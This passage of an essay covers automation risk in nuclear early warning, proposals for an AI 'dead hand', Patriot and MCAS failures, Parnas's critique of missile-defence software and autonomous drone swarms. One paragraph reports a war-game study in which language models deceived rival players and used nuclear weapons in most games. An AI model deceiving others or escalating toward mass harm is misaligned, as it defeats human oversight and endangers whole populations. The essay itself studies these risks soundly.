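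On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system called Oko reported one missile launched from the United States, followed by four more. A rare alignment between the satellites' orbits and sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false reports. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, judged the alarm false because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing after several minutes. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors about the alarm. It is also unclear whether they would have launched if he had called it real, since they too could have waited for radar.

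Perimeter would not have fired in any of these cases, because no bomb had exploded. The alarms are more relevant to launch on warning, the policy of firing before the enemy's missiles land. A machine that did this automatically might have started a nuclear war, depending on which data its designers had chosen for it to use. It would have registered an attack in 1979 if it had relied on the displays, but it might not have fired on any of the three occasions if it had required satellites and radars to agree. Petrov's first reason is the hardest to automate, because he drew on what he knew about why a country would start a nuclear war to conclude that an attack with five missiles made no sense.

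### How often would a confirmed alarm be real?

Even an accurate detector will mostly confirm false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that 1 alarm in 10,000 is real and that a detector is right 99 percent of the time, whether the alarm is real or false. In a million alarms there are 100 real ones, of which it confirms 99. There are also 999,900 false ones, and it wrongly confirms 1 percent of them, or 9,999. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real is therefore:

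99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

The chance that such an alarm signals a real attack is about 1 percent. If a second, independent detector of the same quality confirms the alarm, the chance rises to about 50 percent, and with a third it rises to 99 percent. These figures hold only if the detectors fail for different reasons. In 1979 several command posts received the same training scenario, so the agreement between their screens was not evidence of an attack.

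Suppose instead that an automatic launcher wrongly fires on 1 percent of serious false alarms. The chance of at least one mistaken launch in 30 such alarms is:

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in October 1980 that the American warning system had produced 3,703 low-level alarms in 18 months. Officers had to evaluate 147 of them as possible attacks. NORAD counted 1,152 such evaluations from 1977 to 1984, or about 144 a year, and none involved a real attack.

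Because the record contains no real attacks, it gives only a rough upper limit on the proportion of alarms that are real. If more than 1 in 385 were real on average, the chance of seeing none in 1,152 would be below 5 percent. At that limit, an alarm confirmed by one detector would be real about a fifth of the time. The proportion also changes with political conditions. In a severe crisis, 1 alarm in 100 might be real, and an alarm confirmed by one detector would then be as likely to be real as false. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, when an attack seemed much more plausible than usual.

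The risk of a mistaken launch depends heavily on which alarms count as serious. With a 1 percent error rate per alarm, the 147 alarms that Hart and Goldwater counted would give the launcher a 77 percent chance of a mistaken launch, and 1,152 alarms would make one almost certain. But most of those alarms were easy to dismiss, so a competent launcher would make fewer mistakes on them. If only the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 count, the risk is 3 percent.

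All these figures are calculated as if the alarms were independent, but a program that misread the faulty chip on June 3 would have misread it again on June 6 unless someone had fixed it first.

Officers judged all three famous alarms correctly, but this is weaker evidence of human reliability than it seems. Even if they had a 63 percent chance of getting each alarm wrong, they would still have got all three right about one time in 20. The evidence is also biased, because a mistake might have killed many of the people who would now be counting such mistakes.

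### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an automatic system of its own. They wrote that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a president less time to respond, and that a surprise attack could destroy the command system before anyone used it. They proposed "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", which would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that they made the case again in a later article.

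Shorter warning times are a problem. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to cross between the United States and Russia, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less. An enemy that believed it could destroy the command system first might be tempted to try.

However, governments can guard against decapitation without automating retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz pointed out that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave other people authority to launch in certain circumstances. A surviving commander could then order a launch from submarines that the enemy had failed to find. An officer with this authority might launch without good reason, but can also notice that an attack with only five missiles makes no sense.

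An AI system would also have no real nuclear wars to learn from, a problem Wiener foresaw. Its designers' assumptions could distort its conclusions too. A Soviet computer program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and this contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

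Hacking is another risk. Schwartz and Horowitz cited war games, played by military officers, officials and academics, in which many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. An automatic launcher might make an enemy even more eager to disable it or attack first.

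The proposal makes sense only if the system would prevent more wars than it started. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deliberate attack each year and an automatic system halves it. That prevents one attack every 2,000 years on average, so the system must launch by mistake less often than that. With 144 alarms a year to judge, this means fewer than one mistaken launch in 288,000 alarms. Testing could not establish such a low error rate, because the tests would leave out situations the designers had not thought of. A system that waited for nuclear explosions would face far fewer alarms, but it would do less to address the shrinking time for decisions.

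### Using automation to avoid mistakes

There is a much stronger case for automation that only helps people judge an alarm. Soviet engineers later corrected the error behind Petrov's alarm by comparing Oko's data with data from a satellite in a different orbit. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes newer methods, in which software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd sensor readings that point to broken equipment. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude.

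Better detection would help less than one might expect. In the earlier example, cutting the detector's false confirmations from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the chance that a confirmed alarm is real from 1 percent to 9 percent. Officers would still have to treat most confirmations as mistakes, and a more accurate detector might make that harder, because people tend to trust computers too much (automation bias). An officer in Petrov's position might have worked with the system for ten years without seeing it make an error.

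Agahi also warned that software may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, thought the greatest danger might come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons. If he is right, a person with complete control over the launch could still start a war because of a machine's mistake.

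Recent language models raise a different problem, because they can plan. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models tried to deceive each other and predicted what their opponents would do, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. These models are well behind the strongest of late 2026, and a game with no real victims may encourage recklessness. The results are also little evidence about dumb systems, because a model that chooses to escalate after thinking about its opponent has a very different fault from a chip that turns zeros into twos.

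### Commitments to human control in late 2026

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have stated support for human control. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States (May 2026) | It will keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
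| Russia (2026) | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role, with strict oversight by the highest leaders |
| China (November 2025) | Humans must take "ultimate responsibility", and all relevant weapons must be under human control |
| United Kingdom (June 2022) | It will maintain "human political control" at all times, whatever use it makes of AI |
| France (August 2022, noted again in 2026) | It will maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
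| India (February 2026) | Decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control |
| Pakistan (reply to a 2024 UN resolution) | It supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it |

These promises cover different parts of the process. Petrov's job was to judge a warning, not to decide whether to launch. A promise that people will make the final decision would allow a government to replace him with software, while the American and French promises to keep people involved in "informing" decisions seem to rule that out. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, might satisfy a promise that covers only the final decision, because officers in the bunker make that decision. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found that states have no shared understanding of terms such as "human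 in the loop" and "meaningful human control".

In the defence act for 2025, Congress also made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

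Nuclear-armed states have been less willing to accept a demand from others. On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). An earlier committee vote was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. The United States and Russia were therefore unwilling to vote for human control, although both say they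 follow that principle.

In November 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent referred to "major military" actions but did not mention nuclear weapons. On December 4, the parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

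The wider system of nuclear agreements has weakened. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) noted that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference also ended that year without agreement.

Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), called the promise of a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. He wanted nuclear-armed states to make a formal commitment and to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading toward nuclear escalation. He also urged them to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Moving away from those plans would be useful even if governments never agreed on what human control means,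 because officers would have more time to identify the cause of a false alarm, such as a training scenario, a faulty chip or sunlight on clouds.

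## Defensive systems that fail the people they guard

An air-defence battery has much less time to judge an alarm than a nuclear command post does, and it may have to pick out one missile among thousands of friendly aircraft. Its mistakes kill far fewer people than a mistaken nuclear launch would, so investigators have been able to study them in detail.

### Misses against false alarms

Suppose a battery's software gives each object on its radar a threat score and fires at anything above a threshold. Missiles score 80 on average and friendly aircraft score 40, and both scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Each missile that gets through kills 20 people, and each aircraft has a crew of two. The table shows the average result if 100 missiles and 10,000 friendly aircraft fly past and the battery hits everything it fires at.

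| Threshold for firing | Missiles missed | Friendly aircraft shot down | Total deaths (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 1,587 | 3,180 |
| 60 | 2.3 | 228 | 500 |
| 70 | 15.9 | 13.5 | 340 |
| 80 | 50 | 0.3 | 1,000 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 70 saves 214 aircraft but lets through about 14 more missiles. No threshold removes both errors, because some missiles score lower than some aircraft. The best setting depends on how much harm each missile would do. Of these four settings, 70 is the best, but if each missile carried a nuclear warhead that would kill 100,000 people, the best would be 50, even though the battery would shoot down nearly 1,600 friendly aircraft.

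If a better sensor halved the spread of the scores, a threshold of 60 would miss almost no missiles and shoot down 0.3 aircraft on average. It is also easier to identify threats where few harmless objects resemble them. Dozens of countries have for years used fully autonomous guns to protect warships from missiles at close range, according to Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*.

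### The miss at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a General Accounting Office investigation for Congress, confirmed that the missile killed 28 Americans and found that a software fault had stopped a Patriot air-defence battery from tracking it. The attack wounded 97 people, and no Patriots were launched against the Scud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

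The US Army designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and expected crews to run a battery for only a few hours in one place before moving it. In the Gulf, crews kept their batteries in place for days and used them against Scuds, which flew more than twice as fast as the original targets.

After the radar detected something like a Scud, the software predicted where the object would be next and processed signals only from a window around that position, called the range gate. An object inside the window counted as a confirmed Scud. A larger window would have allowed for larger prediction errors, but it would also have let in more unrelated objects.

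The prediction depended on the time, which the computer's clock counted in tenths of a second. The software multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer cut it off after a fixed number of digits. The stored value was too small by about one part in a million (2^−20), according to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was:

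360,000 × 2^−20 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

This error should have been harmless, because the software needed only the time between two radar pulses. If both times were slow by almost the same amount, subtracting one from the other would remove nearly all of the error. Skeel found that programmers had written a more accurate conversion when they adapted Patriot for fast missiles, but did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The software therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole error in the result and made the system worse than it had been before the change.

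| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | Target is off-centre by 20 percent of the window |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | Target reaches the edge, and the battery loses it |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | Target is far outside the window |

GAO's distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour it gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. The difference does not affect the conclusion, because the battery had been running for five times as long as it took to lose a target.

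The Army's Patriot office learned of the fault on February 11, two weeks before the attack, when it received Israeli data showing the shift after eight hours. Israeli crews had recorded their batteries' performance, but American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The office released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 it warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

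Even a working battery might not have saved the 28 soldiers. GAO later estimated that Patriot intercepted about 9 percent of Scuds during the war, and Theodore Postol of MIT put the rate closer to zero, according to UPI (2003). If either estimate was right, the battery would probably have missed even with an accurate clock.

### The false alarms of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado, which was descending toward its base in Kuwait early on March 23. The battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found several causes:

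- Classification rules: the software identified missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.
- Identification: military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could have tried a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but it did not have the codes loaded.
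- Isolation: the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- Training: the Army had taught crews to fire early and trust the system. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

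The crew had followed the rules for self-defence. American investigators also found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot missile destroyed on April 2. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, attributes the loss partly to the battery's automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, rather than waiting for authorisation as it does in semi-automatic mode. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before anything fired. When a missile track appeared on April 2, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". The officer only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode this was in effect an order to fire.

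According to Hawley, there was no missile, and radar interference had produced the track. The interceptor's seeker then found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, based on a summary from US Central Command, two batteries and their headquarters instead mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the matching reports made all three crews more confident. As with the command posts' screens in 1979, this agreement was weak evidence, because the batteries used the same kind of radar and software.

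Patriot's error rate was low per flight but high per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500. But it engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) puts the figure at three in 12 by including an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired on the battery, and nobody was hurt. To cut the share of engagements against friendly aircraft from 18 percent to 1 percent while still engaging all nine missiles, Patriot would have had to make no more than one mistake in about 450,000 flights.

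The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one. But it found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack and was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) had also performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

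A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard would have met few friendly aircraft there, and any warhead it missed could have destroyed a city, so it made sense to fire readily. Patriot worked lower down, where there were far more objects it could misidentify.

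After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This greatly reduced the risk to friendly aircraft but made it more likely that a ballistic missile would get through, because there would often have been too little time to get permission before it landed. Nobody found out how many missiles the rule would have let through, since Iraq fired no more that Patriot needed to stop.

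### Over-reliance on automation

The Army came out of the 1991 war very confident in Patriot. According to Hawley, it then gave operators less training and put less experienced crews in charge. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

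Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. People who monitor a reliable machine have little to do for long periods, so their attention drifts and they get less practice at doing the job themselves. An Army general described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When the machine makes a mistake, the operators must notice it, work out what is happening and take over, often within seconds.

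More automation may therefore require more training. Hawley wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if somebody is sitting at the controls. He still supported automatic operation against a large missile attack, which could overwhelm people trying to approve each shot. Crews can also trust a machine too little and may then stop it from responding to a real attack.

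Greater human control would not have prevented every disaster of this kind. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. As Ding describes, altitude readings from the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacker. The display had no indicator of whether altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads during combat. An engineer who had used similar systems in Vietnam had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s, but Aegis went into service without one.

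### MCAS

In the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, the pilots tried to override an automated system and failed, so over-reliance does not explain the crashes. The plane's large engines tended to push its nose up further when it was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added a protective function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The plane had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

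In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain pulled it back up more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. In March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The pilots switched off the motor that moved the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

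Boeing had increased the power of MCAS during development. An early version could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time and needed a signal from a second kind of sensor, which measured acceleration. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the acceleration requirement. It assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. America's National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react if MCAS activated alongside the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

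Pilots could still save the plane if they found the right switch in time. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, used the switch to turn off the motor, and landed safely. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by too much. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the controls. The new version will sometimes fail to act when it should, but it is far less likely to push down the nose of a plane that is flying normally.

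### Rules in the wrong situation

Each of these systems followed its rules in a situation its designers had not foreseen. Patriot's clock was accurate enough for a few hours. Its classification rules would have caught many real anti-radiation missiles, and MCAS would have been correct to push the nose down if the angle had really been too steep.

But somebody had usually noticed the problem before people died. Israeli crews had measured the clock error, training exercises had revealed the poor IFF, and a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Ding traces the military accidents to software procurement in which contractors settle the design early and hear from operators only near the end, when changes are expensive. This explanation is more hopeful than Perrow's theory of normal accidents because organisations can listen to operators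 earlier, though that would help less with a weapon that nobody has operated under real conditions.

### Parnas's argument about missile defence

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's proposed missile shield. He had worked on software for military aircraft and had no general objection to weapons, but he argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the shield's software.

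In traditional engineering, he wrote, a small change in input usually causes a small change in output, so an engineer who tests a beam under several loads can predict how it will behave under the loads in between. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change in input can lead to a completely different result. Engineers cannot test every state, so they make software reliable by using it under realistic conditions and correcting the faults they find.

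SDI would not have allowed this. Its programmers could not know exactly how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave, because the Soviets could change them on the day of the attack. They also could not know which sensors, weapons and communication links would survive the start of the attack. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test, and a real one would be over before anyone could correct a fault. Patriot's history supports him on this point. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the 1991 conflict as it learned about Scuds, and each change shut a battery down for at least an hour or two.

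### The replies to Parnas

Simulated attacks can reveal many faults in a defensive system, especially those that appear under heavy load. McCarthy (1985), a founder of AI research, quoted a government study's claim that simulated battles could be more complex and stressful than a real attack, and concluded that the critics had "no basis in computer science for predicting its failure". But designers choose what a simulation includes, and a simulation of Patriot that ran for eight hours at a time would not have shown a battery losing its target after 20 hours. In a later review of Pentagon software, GAO found that some tests had used inaccurate models or had never run the whole system together.

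The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, gave a stronger reply in its *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It agreed that there were firm limits to how complex and reliable software could be, but thought a different design could stay within them. If the parts of the shield needed little coordination, engineers could test a few of them and infer how the whole would perform. The panel also had a more modest goal than Reagan, who wanted to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". It thought an early shield would be useful if it made Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed.

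Loose coordination helps only if the parts fail for different reasons. Suppose that 1,000 warheads have to pass three independent layers of defence, and that each layer stops 90 percent of those that reach it. On average, one warhead gets through. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a fault common to all three layers disables them together. The average number that get through becomes:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 11

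More than nine-tenths of the expected damage now comes from the shared fault, and testing the layers one at a time might never reveal it. Patriot's clock error was a shared fault, because it was in the design that every battery used. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a conclusion similar to Parnas's, finding a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputed that finding.

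### Missile defence in 2026

In January 2025, President Trump revived the idea of a national missile shield by ordering the program now called Golden Dome. The plans include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch. A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so people would have very little time to approve each shot.

Parnas's argument has become weaker for small regional defences. Patriot's record improved from dismal in 1991 to nearly perfect in 2003, although the Iraqi missiles of 2003 were slower than Scuds and did not break up in flight. Its engineers had 12 years between the wars to learn from the real attacks of 1991. A shield against hundreds of nuclear missiles would have no such attacks to learn from, so his argument still applies almost unchanged to that part of Golden Dome.

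Since 1985, programmers have become able to prove mathematically that much larger programs match their specifications. Attempting such a proof would probably have exposed Patriot's inconsistent clock conversions if the specification had required accurate times. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the software was supposed to use the broad criteria. Parnas had already argued that proofs could not make SDI reliable, and no proof can establish what an enemy's decoys will look like.

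Software that learns from data may be better at telling warheads from decoys, but it can be harder to test. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that AI weapons can fail in places where nobody has tested them, even if their training data covered those places. In their example, a system trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe might perform badly in the tropics. Such failures can be hard to detect because people often cannot tell how the model reached its decision.

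A faulty shield would not usually cause a catastrophe by itself. If it missed, the enemy's missiles would do the same damage they would have done without a shield. If it fired at a satellite launch, it might destroy a harmless rocket, which would be dangerous mainly if another nuclear power mistook the shot for the start of a war. The greater danger is that a government would trust an untested shield and take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise have avoided.

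## Autonomous weapons used in large numbers

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person approving each one. A Patriot battery in automatic mode comes close, but it stays in one place and has few interceptors. Drones that choose their own targets can search a much larger area, and an army could release thousands of them at once.

### What the weapon does for itself

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by a UN group of government experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has told it what kind of target to look for, or if it only destroys equipment.

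An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without general reasoning. It compares its sensor data with a target description and attacks something that matches. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives into a radar when it finds one. It can do this without any information about whose radar it is or whether the two sides have just agreed to a ceasefire.

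The hardest targeting judgements depend on context. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) describes how a weapon must tell a rifle from a rake, then consider that a man with a rifle may be a farmer and that a soldier may be too badly wounded to be a lawful target. Software has become much better at recognising objects since 2020, but the farmer and the wounded soldier are still difficult cases. The strongest AI models might handle them fairly well, but small, cheap drones have tight limits on power, computing and sensors, as the think tank Beyond the Horizon points out. Expendable drones will therefore probably run much simpler software.

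The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually be better than soldiers at sparing civilians. A robot feels no fear or anger, and because it is expendable, it can wait longer before firing. Kallenborn replied that robots are valuable equipment, so armies would not want them to wait. That reply is weak for cheap drones. His better objection is that a robot's calm helps only if its judgement is nearly as good as a person's.

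### The scaling argument

If every weapon needs its own operator, the number an army can use at once depends on how many operators it has trained. Suppose an army has 1,000 operators and its factories make 5,000 drones a month. After a year it has 60,000 drones but can fly only 1,000 at a time. If the drones need no operators, one order can release all 60,000. The possible harm then grows with production instead of with the number of soldiers:

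possible harm = weapons released × share that reach a target × harm from each hit

The AI researcher Stuart Russell said that autonomous weapons turn into weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". He made this argument with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which swarms of tiny drones recognise people's faces and kill them.

The argument is a little too simple, because an army still needs people to store, transport, repair and launch its drones. Partial autonomy also lets one person supervise several drones, so the limit loosens gradually. But Kallenborn thought it would be infeasible to give each attack drone its own operator in a swarm of tens of thousands. The work is demanding even with far fewer drones, and about a third of the US Air Force drone operators in one RAND focus group showed signs of burnout.

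Removing the operators also removes people who might notice a mistake. Each operator who sees a school on the screen has a chance to hold fire, but a commander who releases 60,000 drones makes one decision and never sees most of the targets.

### The case that swarms are weapons of mass destruction

A drone swarm, in Kallenborn's sense, is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to each other. He argued that swarms are weapons of mass destruction if they are armed and fully autonomous, meaning that they move and choose targets by themselves. The US government alone had used 20 definitions of "weapon of mass destruction", so he asked instead what distinguishes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from ordinary ones. He considered three features:

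- Amount of harm: a large enough swarm could pass any threshold for mass casualties. His example was 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles.
- Harm to civilians: the software could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and he did not expect that to change soon.
- Method of killing: disease, poison and radiation are unlike ordinary weapons, but a swarm uses bullets and explosives. On this feature, swarms do not qualify.

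The amount of harm can't settle whether a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction, because 10,000 piloted bombers would pass the same threshold and nobody calls a bomber fleet that. Most of the case for the label therefore depends on the harm to civilians, which varies with the place and the software. South Korea has used an automated gun turret in the demilitarised zone on its northern border, where there are almost no civilians to hit. Kallenborn compared this with a turret on the Antarctic sea ice, which would threaten nobody unless someone put it on wheels and it reached a research station. Better software could also make a swarm more discriminating, which isn't possible for a hydrogen bomb used on a city.

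If these swarms were classed as weapons of mass destruction, the treaties that forbid such weapons on the seabed and in orbit would cover them, because those treaties don't define the term. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn also proposed export controls and a debate about when the use of a swarm would justify military intervention. Governments could do both without settling the definition.

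### Cost, range and defences

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has estimated that a small lethal drone could cost as little as $100. He assumed that half the drones would succeed and that delivering them would double the cost, so an attack causing 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. Maas and colleagues compared this with an American Minuteman III missile, which costs about $48.5 million including three nuclear warheads. They concluded that swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction.

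The table extends Aguirre's assumptions to larger attacks and treats every casualty as a death.

| Deaths | Drones needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | $40 million |
| 1 million | 2 million | $400 million |
| 800 million (a tenth of humanity) | 1.6 billion | $320 billion |

Even the largest sum is less than the United States spends on defence in a year, so the main obstacle would be production rather than money. Consumers bought about 5 million drones in 2020, and at that rate factories would need 320 years to make 1.6 billion. The success rate would also fall long before the attack was over, because people would take shelter and governments would shoot back.

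Range and delivery make the attack even harder. The drones that are easiest to make in huge numbers are small and can't fly far or carry much. Larger drones can, but they cost more and are easier to shoot down. An attacker with millions of short-range drones would have to move them close to their targets on several continents without anyone noticing.

Defences against drones are also much more common than defences against nuclear weapons. They include guns, lasers, radio jamming and nets, and researchers at Bard College counted 537 counter-drone systems on the market. Kallenborn therefore thought swarms would be poor strategic deterrents, since a government can't be sure its threat would work. It is uncertain how well the defences would perform against a large swarm. In January 2018, Syrian rebels sent about a dozen crude drones against Russian forces. Russia claimed to have stopped them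 all, while the rebels claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher. Neither claim is well supported, and the drones were not a swarm because they did not coordinate with each other. Civilians in an ordinary city would have hardly any protection.

### Could they cause a global catastrophe?

Maas and colleagues concluded that autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future. They defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world, within a period of up to several years. A swarm that did not meet this threshold would be far below the stricter one of a tenth of humanity.

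Their argument relied heavily on limited production. A 2019 forecast expected armed forces to buy only about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade. They thought an attack large enough to meet their threshold might become possible if the whole commercial drone industry switched to weapons, but they considered this unrealistic both industrially and politically. They also argued that states that wanted to kill on that scale already had nuclear weapons.

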